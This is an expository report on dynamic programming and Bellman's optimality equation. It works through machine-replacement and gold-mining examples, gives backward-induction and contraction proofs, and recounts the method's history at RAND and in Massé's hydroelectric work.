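# Dynamic programming and Bellman's optimality equation: exact solution of multistage decision problems and what it costs

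## What a multistage decision problem is

Dynamic programming is a method for solving problems that involve a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. For example, a shop that orders too much stock this week will need less next week and have less money to buy it. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the method in the early 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he called such problems multi-stage decision processes and wrote that they arise in nearly every part of modern life. His examples include production lines, the scheduling of patients at a clinic, the long-term investments of universities, purchasing for department stores and armies, and the replacement of machinery in factories.

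A small version of the machine replacement problem can be solved by hand. A factory owns one machine, which is either good or worn at the start of each stage (a week, say). A good machine costs nothing to run and has a 0.5 probability of being worn by the next stage. If the machine is worn, the owner can either run it at a cost of 2, in which case it stays worn, or replace it at a cost of 5 and have a good one at the next stage. The owner discounts later costs, multiplying them by 0.9 for every stage of delay.

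| Machine now | Action | Cost of the stage | Machine at the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 0 | good or worn, probability 0.5 each |
| worn | run | 2 | worn |
| worn | replace | 5 | good |

An owner who looks only at the current stage never replaces a machine, because 2 is less than 5, but then pays 2 again at every later stage. Replacement costs 3 more today and buys a machine that runs free for two stages on average (one for certain, a second with probability one half, a third with probability one quarter, and so on). Ignoring the 0.9 for now, two free stages save the owner 4, so replacement is better if the factory has a long future. If the factory shuts down next week, the cheaper action is better, even though the machine and the prices are the same.

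Bellman gave another example of the same trap. The owner of a gold-mining machine has two mines, and each dig either brings up a fixed share of a mine's gold or wrecks the machine for good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dig in the first mine brings up gold worth 100 with probability 0.6, and a dig in the second brings up 50 with probability 0.9. The first mine has the higher immediate expected gain, 60 against 45, but an owner who means to dig once in each should start with the second. That order yields 45 + 0.9 × 60 = 99 on average, while starting with the first yields 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 87. According to Bellman, the owner in this problem should compare the mines by their ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. He added that this simple rule fails in more complicated problems, which is a reason to want a general method.

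### The parts of the model

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, trace the name to a book Bellman published in 1957, though people had studied such problems earlier, including reservoir management in the 1940s.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects future costs and what happens next. The machine has two states, good and worn. In Tetris, one of Puterman and Chan's examples, the state is the configuration of the screen and the shape still to be placed. An *action* is a choice available in a state, and the available actions may differ from state to state. When the machine is good, for example, the owner's only action is to run it.

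The state and the action together determine the cost of the stage and the *transition probabilities*, which are the probabilities of each possible next state. These probabilities describe only the net change between one decision and the next. A shop's stock may rise and fall all week with deliveries and sales, but the model records only the stock level when the next order is due.

The *horizon* is the number of stages left to decide. When it is finite, the model usually adds a terminal cost that depends on the final state (a worn machine sells for less as scrap). An infinite horizon suits a factory with no closing date.

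The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a cost once for each stage it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 2 counts as 1.8 one stage from now and 1.62 two stages from now. When costs are sums of money, discounting reflects that money later is worth less than money now. Puterman and Chan give a second interpretation that does not involve money. Suppose the factory has a 10% chance of closing after every stage, for reasons unrelated to the machine. Then the expected total of the undiscounted costs up to closing equals the discounted total with γ = 0.9. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the stages never end. No stage in the example costs more than 5, so the discounted total cannot exceed 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50.

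### What a state has to contain

The "Markov" in the name means that, given the present state and action, the past does not affect the next state or the cost of the stage. Whether this holds depends a good deal on how the modeller defines the state. In the example, a good machine wears out with probability 0.5 however long it has been running, so "good" is enough to describe its state. If older machines wore out more often, the state would also have to include the machine's age.

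The state can also include prices. *Machine Replacement with Stochastic Costs*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a machine whose replacement price changes randomly. The owner learns both the machine's deterioration and the current price before choosing whether to keep it, and needs both because today's price helps predict tomorrow's.

Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, turns this into a test that a modeller can apply. A state is a function of the history that is necessary and sufficient, together with whatever new information arrives from outside, to compute three things: the costs, the limits on what the decision maker may do, and the transitions. His example is a battery whose owner buys electricity from the grid and sells it back. If tomorrow's price depends only on today's price and chance, the state is the charge in the battery and today's price.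 Now let the price follow

p(t+1) = θ₀ p(t) + θ₁ p(t−1) + θ₂ p(t−2) + noise,

where the θs are known constants. Today's price no longer suffices to work out the distribution of tomorrow's. The state has to be the charge and the last three prices, and each day the newest price enters the list and the oldest drops out.

Many authors would say here that the price process is not Markovian but that the modeller can make it so by enlarging the state. Powell objects to this wording. He defines a state as all the information the model needs, so today's price alone was never the state, and "all properly modeled systems are Markovian". Bertsekas (2015), in *Lecture Slides*, treats the enlargement as a routine step called state augmentation, and notes that dynamic programming still applies but the problem gets bigger. They differ mostly in terminology, since both end up with the same four numbers in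 the state.

The size of the state still matters in practice. If the modeller rounds prices to 100 levels, one price can take 100 values and three prices together can take a million, and each combination is a separate state at every level of charge. This is why "necessary" matters as much as "sufficient" in Powell's definition. Puterman and Chan (2021), in *Examples and Applications*, call the choice of states the most important step in building a model, and advise including all the information that the actions, rewards and transitions require and no more. This assumes that the decision maker can observe the state. The problem is harder when they cannot, as when an owner cannot tell a worn machine from a good one.

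### Policies and what they cost

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, and the rule may differ from stage to stage. Unlike a plan fixed in advance, it lets the decision maker respond to what has happened. Bertsekas illustrates this with a two-game chess match. In each game the player can play timidly, which leads to a draw or a loss, or boldly, which leads to a win or a loss, with a loss more likely.

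Suppose timid play draws with probability 0.9, bold play wins with probability 0.45, and a coin decides the match if the score is level. The best plan fixed in advance is to play boldly twice, which wins the match with probability 0.45. The policy "play timidly if ahead, otherwise boldly" wins with probability 0.55. So a player who loses more games than he wins in either style is still the favourite, because he can look at the score before the second game. If chance plays no part, the best fixed plan does as well as the best policy, since the decision maker can foresee every state.

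To compare policies one needs a number for each. The *cost-to-go* of a policy π from a state s is the expected total discounted cost from s onwards under that policy:

Jπ(s) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c₀ is the cost of the present stage, c₁ that of the next, and so on, when the process starts in s and the decision maker follows π. With a finite horizon, the sum stops at the last stage and includes the terminal cost. Since only the expected value counts, the decision maker is indifferent between a certain cost of 100 and an even chance of 0 or 200. This criterion is wrong for people who would prefer one of these to the other.

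The *optimal cost-to-go* is the least that any policy can achieve:

J*(s) = the minimum of Jπ(s) over all policies π.

A policy is optimal if its cost-to-go equals J*(s) in every state s. Standard problems have such a policy, although it is not obvious that a single policy could do this for every starting state.

If the machine starts out worn and the owner never replaces it, it costs 2 at every stage, so the cost-to-go of this policy is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Replacing it once, today, and never again costs 5 but avoids a running cost of 2 today, another 2 at the next stage, another 2 with probability one half at the stage after, and so on. The discounted savings are 2 + 1.8/(1 − 0.45), or about 5.27, so the total falls from 20 to about 19.73. J*(worn) is therefore at most about 19.73, and it may be lower because replacing the machine again later may reduce the total further.

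The margin is thin, and it depends on γ. At γ = 0.8 the same replacement avoids only about 4.67 and no longer pays.

This report minimises costs. Much of the literature maximises rewards instead, including Bellman's address and Puterman and Chan's chapters. A cost is a negative reward, so the machine's costs of 0, 2 and 5 become rewards of 0, −2 and −5, every minimum becomes a maximum, and the cost-to-go of 20 becomes a "value" of −20. The optimal policies are the same.

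The vocabulary also varies. Bertsekas calls an action a control and writes it u, and Powell calls it a decision and writes it x. In Van Roy's (2025) *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01*, an agent applies actions to an environment.

### Why nobody lists the policies

One could apply the definition of J* directly by listing every policy, computing the cost of each, and keeping the cheapest. This would work for the machine. At each of the 12 stages, the owner's only real choice is what to do if the machine is worn, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 policies.

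Checking every policy is infeasible even for small problems. Puterman and Chan picture a policy as a lookup table, with a row for each state, a column for each stage and an action in each cell. A problem with 10 states and 12 stages has 120 cells. If each cell can hold any of 3 actions, there are 3^120, or about 1.8 × 10^57, possible tables. A computer that checked a billion billion policies every second would need more than 10^21 times the present age of the universe to check them all. This count includes only policies that depend on the current state and the stage. A policy may also depend on the whole history of states and actions, and there are vastly more policies of that kind.

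Problems without randomness are little easier. Wu (2026), in an MIT lecture on dynamic programming, considers the shortest route through a network of N cities. There are N − 1 choices from the first city, then N − 2, and so on, so listing the routes takes work of the order of N!. With 20 cities, there are about 1.2 × 10^17 sequences. Wu notes that this is wasteful because the same stretches of road recur. Two routes that reach the same city by way of different cities have the same remaining journey, but listing every route means adding up the length of that journey separately for each.

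Bellman objected to listing because it requires too much information. To act well today, it is enough to have a rule that gives the decision for the current state, without the complete sequence of future decisions. For the problem with 3^120 policies, such a rule has only 120 entries. Dynamic programming fills them in by computing J* for every state, using what Bellman called the principle of optimality. In standard discounted problems, any policy that acts greedily on J* is optimal. The work for each state is modest, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so for many large problems people replace the exact table with a fitted function and accept weaker guarantees.

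## Solving backwards from the last stage

A multistage problem is easy when only one stage is left, because no later decisions remain. The best action is the one with the lowest sum of immediate and terminal cost. Suppose the factory closes after this week and the machine will then be worth nothing as scrap. If the machine is worn, its owner should run it at a cost of 2 instead of replacing it at a cost of 5.

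With two weeks left, the owner already knows that the last week will cost 2 with a worn machine and nothing with a good one. Running a worn machine now therefore costs 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and replacing it costs 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, so the owner keeps running it. The owner then uses these results to choose what to do with three weeks left, and so on back to the present. This is called *backward induction*.

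### The principle of optimality

Bellman's principle of optimality justifies working backwards. In an address he gave in 1953 and published in 1954, Bellman said that in an optimal policy, whatever the first state and the first decisions, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. Otherwise, the decision maker could switch to a better continuation from some state that the policy reaches. This would lower the expected total without changing what had already accumulated, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

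Bellman derived an equation from the principle in a few lines. He began with a process in which chance plays no part and only the final state matters. Let f_N(p) be the best return from N stages starting in state p. A first decision k turns p into a new state T_k(p) with N − 1 stages to go, and the best return from there is, by definition, f_{N−1}(T_k(p)). The decision maker should choose k to make this as large as possible:

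f_N(p) = max over k of f_{N−1}(T_k(p)).

If the decision determines only the probabilities of the next state, the expected value of f_{N−1} takes the place of f_{N−1}.

Most problems also have a cost at every stage, which adds one term. Let Jₙ(s) be the optimal cost-to-go from state s with n stages left, c(s,a) the cost of taking action a in s, and P(s′|s,a) the probability that the next state is s′. Then

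Jₙ(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Jₙ₋₁(s′)],

where the sum runs over all the possible next states s′, and J₀(s) is the terminal cost. This is the finite-horizon recursion. It gives J₁ from J₀, J₂ from J₁, and so on.

### The machine, week by week

The recursion gives these numbers for the machine when the terminal cost is 0:

| Stages left | Cost-to-go if good | If worn: run now | If worn: replace now | Better action if worn |
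|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | run |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 5 | run |
| 3 | 2.115 | 5.42 | 5.81 | run |
| 4 | 3.391 | 6.878 | 6.904 | run |
| 5 | 4.621 | 8.190 | 8.052 | replace |

The cost-to-go of a worn machine is the smaller of the two middle figures in its row. Each row depends only on the row above it. For example, with three stages left, a good machine costs nothing this week and is equally likely to be good or worn next week, so its cost-to-go is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 3.8) = 2.115.

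The owner should run a worn machine with four or fewer stages left and replace it with five or more. Replacing costs 3 more today than running, but the owner then has a good machine next week instead of a worn one. The gap Dₙ is the cost-to-go of a worn machine minus that of a good one, with n stages left. Replacing is cheaper with n stages left if 0.9 × Dₙ₋₁ is more than 3, that is, if Dₙ₋₁ exceeds 3.333.

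With one stage left the gap is 2, the running cost that a good machine avoids. With more stages left, a good machine avoids the same 2 at once and has an even chance of still being good a week later. So, for as long as running is the better choice,

Dₙ = 2 + 0.45 Dₙ₋₁.

This gives gaps of 2, 2.9, 3.305 and 3.487. The third is just below 3.333 and the fourth is above it, so replacement first becomes worthwhile with five stages left. With fewer stages left, too few weeks remain for the new machine to recover the extra 3.

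The decision does not switch back at longer horizons. Once the owner replaces worn machines, the gap follows Dₙ = 5 − 0.45 Dₙ₋₁ instead. It then settles near 3.448 and never drops below 3.43.

### Proof that the recursion works

Bellman did not regard the principle as a proof. In a passage from his autobiography, which Dreyfus reprints in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, his colleague Oliver Gross complained that the principle was not rigorous. "Of course not," Bellman replied. "It's not even precise." He thought that a good principle should guide the intuition.

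The principle of optimality is imprecise, because a policy can be optimal from today's state and still prescribe a bad decision in a state that it never reaches. Its remaining decisions therefore need not be optimal everywhere. In any case, the owner of the machine needs the converse, that a policy built by the recursion is optimal. The proof is by induction on the number of stages left.

The claim is that, for every n and every state s, no policy has an expected cost below Jₙ(s), and the policy that always takes the minimising action achieves Jₙ(s). When n = 0, no decisions remain, so every policy incurs the terminal cost J₀(s) and the claim holds.

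Now suppose that the claim holds for n − 1 stages. Take any policy at all, and let a be the action it takes in s with n stages left. It pays c(s,a) and moves to some next state s′. From there its expected cost is at least Jₙ₋₁(s′), because the claim for n − 1 covers every policy. Its total expected cost is therefore at least

c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Jₙ₋₁(s′),

and this is at least Jₙ(s), because Jₙ(s) is the minimum of that expression over all actions. A policy that tosses a coin between actions pays an average of such expressions, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. So no policy does better than Jₙ(s).

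The decision maker achieves Jₙ(s) by taking the minimising action now and following the recursion's policy for the remaining n − 1 stages. Both "at least" steps then become equalities, which proves the claim for n stages and, by induction, for any finite horizon.

The proof also shows that one policy can be optimal from every starting state, because the minimising action in one state does not restrict the choice in another. It also shows that remembering the past gives no advantage. The comparison included policies that use the whole history, and their expected future costs could not fall below Jₙ₋₁(s′), because in a Markov decision process the history does not affect what happens after s′. The argument requires that the total cost be a sum over stages and that the decision maker care only about its expected value. It can fail for other objectives.

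### A rule for each state

Bellman remarked that a decision maker needs only a rule for the current state, and the recursion provides that rule. The classical approach treats 12 decisions as 12 unknowns and looks for the best combination. With three actions per stage and no randomness, there are 3^12 = 531,441 combinations. The recursion compares at most three alternatives at a time, because the costs-to-go already include the effect of all later decisions.

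With five stages left, the owner of a worn machine compares 2 + 0.9 × 6.878 with 5 + 0.9 × 3.391 and replaces the machine. He does not have to plan what to do with a worn machine the week after next, because next week he will look at the machine again and consult the row for four stages.

Bellman acknowledged that when chance plays no part, one can think of the solution as either a sequence of decisions or a rule. When chance is involved, the decision maker usually needs the rule, as the chess player did.

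Bellman also pointed out that the optimal costs-to-go and the optimal policies determine each other. Given the costs-to-go, one can find every optimal policy by identifying the actions that attain the minimum, and any one optimal policy is enough to compute the costs-to-go. Actions may tie, so several policies may be optimal, but each state and stage has only one optimal cost-to-go.

Bellman was slow to see how widely this applied. In passages that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman recalled that he had developed the theory for problems involving chance and had not thought of using it to control systems that behave predictably. He eventually realised that an engineer also wants a policy, which says what to do in each part of the state space with a given amount of time left. He wrote that he should have seen this several years earlier.

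### Counting the work

For each state and action, the recursion multiplies the probability of every possible next state by the cost-to-go of that state. Over the whole problem this takes at most

stages × states² × actions

multiplications, apart from a few more for the discount factor. The problem with 3^120 policies had 10 states, 12 stages and 3 actions, so the recursion solves it with 12 × 10² × 3 = 3,600 multiplications, which a patient person could do by hand. If the horizon doubles to 24 stages, the multiplications double to 7,200, while the number of policies is squared.

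This saving depends on storing the results. Without stored results, a recursive function would compute J₁₂(s) by calling J₁₁ for every action and every next state, each of those calls would call J₁₀ in the same way, and so on down to the terminal costs. With 3 actions and 10 possible next states, each call makes 30 more, so the program would make 30^12 calls, or about 5 × 10^17, at the terminal stage. At a billion calls a second, that would take about 17 years.

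The answer would be correct, but the program would have computed the same few numbers an enormous number of times. The problem has only 120 costs-to-go, one for each state at each stage, and a program that keeps them in a table computes each one only once. It can fill the table from the last stage back, as in the machine example, or it can start from the present state and store each value the first time it needs it, which programmers call memoisation. Memoisation saves work if many states can never arise from the present one.

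The principle of optimality accounts for only part of the improvement. It reduces the work from evaluating about 10^57 policies to making about 10^17 function calls, and storing the results in a table reduces that to 3,600 multiplications.

### Gold mines and atomic bombs

Bellman first worked on these questions at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, a research organisation whose main client was the US Air Force. The gold-mining problem dates from this period. In its full form, the owner keeps digging until a failed dig wrecks the machine. The two mines hold amounts x and y of gold. A dig in the first mine succeeds with probability p, in which case it brings up a fraction r of the gold there. For the second mine, the probability is q and the fraction is s.

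The state is the pair (x, y). If f(x, y) is the largest expected amount of gold that the owner can still bring up, the principle of optimality gives

f(x, y) = the larger of p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)] and q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)].

The number of digs has no fixed limit, so f appears on both sides and there is no last stage to start from. But this problem has a shortcut. Compare a dig in the first mine followed by one in the second with the same two digs in reverse. In either order the machine survives both with probability pq and leaves the same amounts in the ground, so only the gold from these two digs matters. It is prx + pqsy on average in the first order and qsy + pqrx in the second. The first order is better if

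prx/(1 − p) > qsy/(1 − q).

Each side is the expected gain from a dig divided by the probability of losing the machine, which is the ratio rule that Bellman gave. (The formula printed in his address has 1 − r and 1 − s as the denominators, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose the mines hold 200 and 100, every dig brings up half of what is left, and digs succeed with probability 0.6 in the first mine and 0.9 in the second. The ratios are 60/0.4 = 150 and 45/0.1 = 450, so the owner starts with the second mine. Its ratio then falls to 225, still above 150, so he digs there again. It then falls to 112.5, so he moves to the first mine and alternates from then on.

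The rule works only if the owner can keep digging. If he can dig only once, he should choose the first mine, which yields 60 on average against 45 for the second, even though its ratio is only a third as high. Wrecking the machine does not matter if he will never use it again. As with the worn machine, the best action depends on the number of stages left.

According to his autobiography, Bellman was struck that the solution took the form of an action. He could say where to dig without first working out f, and he had never met an equation like that. He and his colleagues Samuel Karlin and Hal Shapiro tried hard to solve the general case but failed.

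Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, traces the gold-mining problem to a 1951 RAND project on how to use scarce atomic bombs over a series of air strikes. The delicate machine stands for a bomber that anti-aircraft fire may bring down, the mines for two targets, and the gold for the damage done to them. The mining story was a version that Bellman could publish. The probabilities came from RAND's studies, and by 1950 its staff had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations. Klein adds that the Air Force cared more about having a rule to follow on each mission than about the total damage to expect, so a solution in the form of a policy suited it. Bellman also gave the problem a military origin in his autobiography, where he wrote that the gold-mining equation arose in "multi-strike analysis".

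### Who worked backwards first

The French engineer Pierre Massé solved a problem this way before Bellman did. He was working on hydroelectric dams in the Pyrenees when the Second World War began and coal became very scarce. Every month the managers of the electricity network had to decide how much water to release to save coal immediately and how much to hold back to save coal later. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, describes the end of summer as the hardest time to decide. Three autumns in four were wet, so a full reservoir would probably overflow and waste water, but an empty one meant a shortage if the autumn was dry.

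Massé worked out his method in 1940 and published it in the journal of the Paris statistical society as *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique* (Massé, 1944). His rule was to release more water if an extra unit would be worth more in the turbines now than it was expected to be worth in the reservoir. The expected value in the reservoir is harder to calculate, and Massé found it by starting from a future date and working back month by month, using probabilities for water inflow and power demand. This value corresponds to the gap in the machine example, since it is the difference that one more unit of water makes to the cost-to-go.

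Massé's work had a lasting influence on the French electricity industry but attracted less notice elsewhere. Girlich, in *A Study of some Early Investigations into Controlled Stochastic Processes*, finds a principle of optimality in the book Massé published in 1946 and considers the neglect of Massé undeserved. Meslier and Sandrin, who had used his technique for years to manage hydroelectric reserves, remarked in *Résolution de problèmes d'optimisation dynamique par programmation dynamique marginaliste* (1981) that it had received little attention compared with dynamic programming.

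In the United States the same reasoning came out of statistics. During the war Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which an inspector decides after each test whether to accept a batch of goods, reject it or test another item. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) studied the general problem of choosing at each stage between taking a final action and paying for more information. Girlich credits them with using backward induction to solve it.

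Suppose the inspector can afford at most ten tests. After the tenth, he has to accept or reject. After the ninth, he compares the expected cost of deciding now with the price of one more test plus the expected cost of deciding after it. The state is what he has learned so far.

Two years later Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, applied a recursion to stocks of goods with uncertain demand. They had written the paper at RAND in the summer of 1950, and added a note regretting that they had not known of Massé's work in time. They started from a rule that businesses already used: when the stock falls to a level s or below, order enough to bring it up to S. If l(y) is the expected loss in the coming period with a stock of y, the expected total loss L(y) under this rule satisfies

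L(y) = l(y) + γ × expected L(next period's stock).

This equation gives the cost of one policy with fixed values of s and S, and it contains no minimum. The authors then looked for the values that minimize this cost. Dynamic programming instead chooses the best order separately for every level of stock, so it can also show whether the best policy has the assumed form. According to Klein's history, Bellman, Irving Glicksberg and Gross were the first to study inventories in this way, in 1955, and Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that a rule of the s-and-S type is optimal under broad assumptions.

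In a 1957 address that Klein reproduces, Kenneth Arrow, who had a part in two of these papers, traced the explicit recognition of the principle of optimality to Massé and Wald, and credited Bellman with being the first to see how general the procedure was. This seems fair, because the earlier authors each had a method for one kind of problem, while Bellman used a single form of equation for investment, mining, the calculus of variations and two-player games. On games, he cited a recent paper by Lloyd Shapley.

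### The name

Bellman became interested in multistage decision processes in the summer of 1949, when Ed Paxson of RAND suggested that he work on them. He also spent the autumn of 1950 at RAND, and wrote that his first task was to find a name for these processes. In his account, which Dreyfus reprints, the Secretary of Defense, a man named Wilson, had a "pathological fear and hatred of the word, research", and presumably liked mathematics even less. Bellman wanted to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics on Air Force money, so he picked a name that he thought not even a congressman could object to. He chose "programming" because he was interested in planning and decision making, and "dynamic" because it suggested change over time and nobody could use it as an insult.

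Bellman cannot have chosen the name "dynamic programming" to placate Charles Wilson as Secretary of Defense, as his 1984 autobiography says he did. Wilson took office in January 1953, and Bellman had already published a paper with the term in its title in 1952. In the autumn of 1950, when Bellman says he chose the name, George Marshall was Secretary. Bellman may have mixed up events from different years.

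Bellman's use of the word "programming" followed existing practice. Klein points out that the US armed forces had long used it for drawing up plans and schedules, whereas people who wrote instructions for early computers called their work coding. George Dantzig was already working on linear programming when Bellman first came to RAND in 1948.

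## The equation for problems without a last stage

Backward induction starts from the last stage, and a factory with no closing date does not have one. The machine's costs-to-go point to another method when the closing date moves further away:

| Stages left | Cost-to-go if good | Cost-to-go if worn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.621 | 8.052 |
| 20 | 13.273 | 16.721 |
| 50 | 15.422 | 18.870 |
| 100 | 15.517 | 18.965 |

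The figures stop growing because a cost 100 weeks from now counts for less than 0.003% of its amount. With this many stages left, one more makes almost no difference, so Jₙ and Jₙ₋₁ are nearly the same function. If a single function J* takes the place of both in the finite-horizon recursion, the result is *Bellman's optimality equation*:

J*(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) J*(s′)].

The number of stages has dropped out. J* is now on both sides, so the equation no longer gives one row of a table from the row before. It is a set of simultaneous equations, one for each state. The machine has two:

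J*(good) = 0.9 × [0.5 J*(good) + 0.5 J*(worn)]

J*(worn) = the smaller of 2 + 0.9 J*(worn) and 5 + 0.9 J*(good).

The first equation gives J*(good) = (9/11) J*(worn). If replacing a worn machine is the better choice, then J*(worn) = 5 + 0.9 × (9/11) J*(worn), so J*(worn) = 18.966 and J*(good) = 15.517. Running the worn machine for one more week would cost 2 + 0.9 × 18.966 = 19.069, which is more than 18.966, so replacing is indeed better. If running were better, J*(worn) would be 20 and J*(good) would be 16.364, but replacement would then cost only 19.727, which is a contradiction.

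We can solve a problem with two states by guessing which action is best and then checking the guess. This does not prove that the equation always has exactly one solution, or that the solution is the least cost any policy can achieve.

### Why there is exactly one solution

The *Bellman operator*, T, turns any guess J into a new function TJ:

(TJ)(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) J(s′)].

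Backward induction applies T repeatedly, starting from the terminal cost. A solution of the optimality equation is a fixed point of T, meaning a function that T leaves unchanged.

T reduces the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous value. For the machine, suppose the first guess is 0 in both states, and the second is 10 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. T turns the first guess into 0 for a good machine and 2 for a worn one, and the second into 13.5 and 14. The difference for a good machine grows from 10 to 13.5, while the difference for a worn one falls from 20 to 12. The largest difference therefore falls from 20 to 13.5, which is below the limit of 20γ = 18.

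To prove this, let J and K be any two guesses and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Pick a state s, and let a be the action that attains the minimum for K. The same action is available when the guess is J, though it may not be the best one, so

(TJ)(s) ≤ c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) J(s′).

In every state J is at most K + d, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is at most

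c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) K(s′) + γd = (TK)(s) + γd.

Hence (TJ)(s) exceeds (TK)(s) by at most γd. By the same argument with J and K exchanged, (TK)(s) exceeds (TJ)(s) by at most γd. This holds for every state s, so the largest difference between TJ and TK is at most γd. An operator with this property is called a *contraction*.

The equation therefore cannot have two different solutions. Applying T would leave both unchanged, so the largest difference d between them would stay the same, but it would also have to be at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0.

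A solution also exists, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. Suppose T is applied repeatedly to any starting guess. If the first application changes no state's figure by more than b, the second changes none by more than γb, the third by more than γ²b, and so on. After n applications, the remaining changes add up to at most γⁿb/(1 − γ), which goes to 0, so the figures converge to a limit. T leaves this limit unchanged, because it takes guesses that are close together to results that are closer still, so the limit is a solution.

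We still need to show that the fixed point is the least achievable cost. Applying T n times to a guess of 0 everywhere gives Jₙ, which is the least expected cost over n stages with no terminal cost, by the induction proof for finite horizons. An infinite horizon adds the costs from stage n onwards. As UCSB's *Dynamic Programming Lecture #15* notes, their discounted total is at most Gγⁿ/(1 − γ), where G is the largest cost of any stage. This bound holds for every policy, so the least cost over an infinite horizon differs from Jₙ by at most this amount. For the machine, the bound is 50 × 0.9ⁿ. The difference goes to 0 as n grows, so the limit of Jₙ is both the fixed point and the optimal cost-to-go.

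The contraction also bounds how quickly repeated application converges. Starting from 0, the largest error for the machine after n applications is at most 18.966 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.01 at n = 72. Repeated application is therefore a practical algorithm, called value iteration.

### What the proof needs

The contraction proof used very little about Markov decision processes. Light (2023) isolates two properties of T in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*. First, T is *monotone*, meaning that raising the guess in some states without lowering it in any never lowers the result. Second, adding a constant to the guess in every state adds γ times that constant to the result. David Blackwell pointed out in 1965 that any operator with these two properties is a contraction.

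Denardo (1967), in *Contraction Mappings in the Theory Underlying Dynamic Programming*, built a general theory on contraction and monotonicity. Contraction alone guarantees that the equation has a unique solution. Monotonicity makes that solution the best achievable return, because improving the return from later stages never reduces the total.

Machine-learning texts often use a version of the equation with a separate value, *Q*(s,a), for each state and action. This is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For a worn machine, *Q* is 19.069 for running it and 18.966 for replacing it. The operator for this version takes the minimum over the actions available in the next state, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same contraction property for it.

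Continuous states, such as a stock of oil or a price, can cause a technical difficulty. Light repeats a known example in which the state s and the action a are both numbers between 0 and 1. The decision maker earns 1 if the pair (s,a) lies in a set B, and nothing otherwise. The best one-stage reward is then 1 only in the states where some action gives a pair in B. These states form the projection of B onto the s-axis, which may not be a *Borel set*, the kind of set probability theory usually works with, even when B is one. T then turns a guess of 0 into a function outside the usual class, and the contraction argument cannot proceed within that class.

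Modellers rarely meet this problem, and it does not arise with finitely many states and actions. Light's sufficient conditions for avoiding it include bounded, continuous rewards, transition probabilities that vary continuously, and a closed and bounded set of actions that varies continuously with the state. Another remedy is to work with a wider class of functions.

### One rule for every week

With a closing date, the owner replaces a worn machine until four weeks are left, and then stops replacing it. Without a closing date, the number of weeks left is always infinite, so the problem in a given state is the same next week as it is today, and the best action need not change. A policy that uses the same rule at every stage is *stationary*, and the greedy policy for J* is stationary and optimal.

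To see why, let μ be the greedy policy. Its action attains the minimum in every state, so

J*(s) = c(s,μ(s)) + γ × expected J*(next state).

The same equation holds at the next state, so we can substitute it for J* on the right, and repeat this for each later state. After n substitutions, J*(s) equals the expected discounted cost of the first n stages under μ plus γⁿ times the expected J* of the state reached. J* is bounded, so the last term goes to 0 as n grows, and the total expected discounted cost of μ from s is J*(s). This is the least cost any policy can achieve, so μ is optimal. The owner's whole solution is therefore to run a good machine and replace a worn one at every stage.

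An optimal policy may not exist if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose a job can be done at any price of the form 1 + 1/k (2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on), but never for exactly 1. Whatever price the decision maker pays, a cheaper one was available. Light's theorem still gives a stationary policy arbitrarily close to the optimum. Blackwell proved in *On Stationary Policies* (1970) that if any optimal policy exists, then a stationary one does, according to the abstract at Celebratio, an online archive on mathematicians.

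### What fails without discounting

Suppose that the owner of a disused shed can leave it standing for another week at no cost, or pay 1 to demolish it, after which there is nothing more to pay. There is no discounting. Leaving it alone forever costs nothing, so the optimal cost-to-go is 0. But the optimality equation for the standing shed is

J = min(J, 1),

and every number up to 1 satisfies it. J = 0 is a solution, but so are J = 1, J = 0.5 and J = −7. If the shed costs −7 from next week on and nothing this week, it also costs −7 from this week on, and nothing in the equation rules this out.

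With a discount factor below 1, the equation would be J = min(γJ, 1), whose only solution is 0. The contraction proof fails at γ = 1 because T is no longer guaranteed to shrink the largest difference, only not to increase it. Applying T repeatedly may also fail to reach the right answer. A guess of 1 stays at 1, a guess of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a guess of 3 falls to 1 and stays there. Starting from 0 gives the right answer in this example.

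The shed is one case of a family of problems in Bertsekas's *Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2022), in which waiting costs a and leaving costs b, so that J = min(a + J, b). With b = 1, if waiting costs even 0.01, the only solution is J = 1, which is also the true optimum because waiting forever now costs an infinite amount. The optimal cost therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when a rises from 0 to any positive value, however small.

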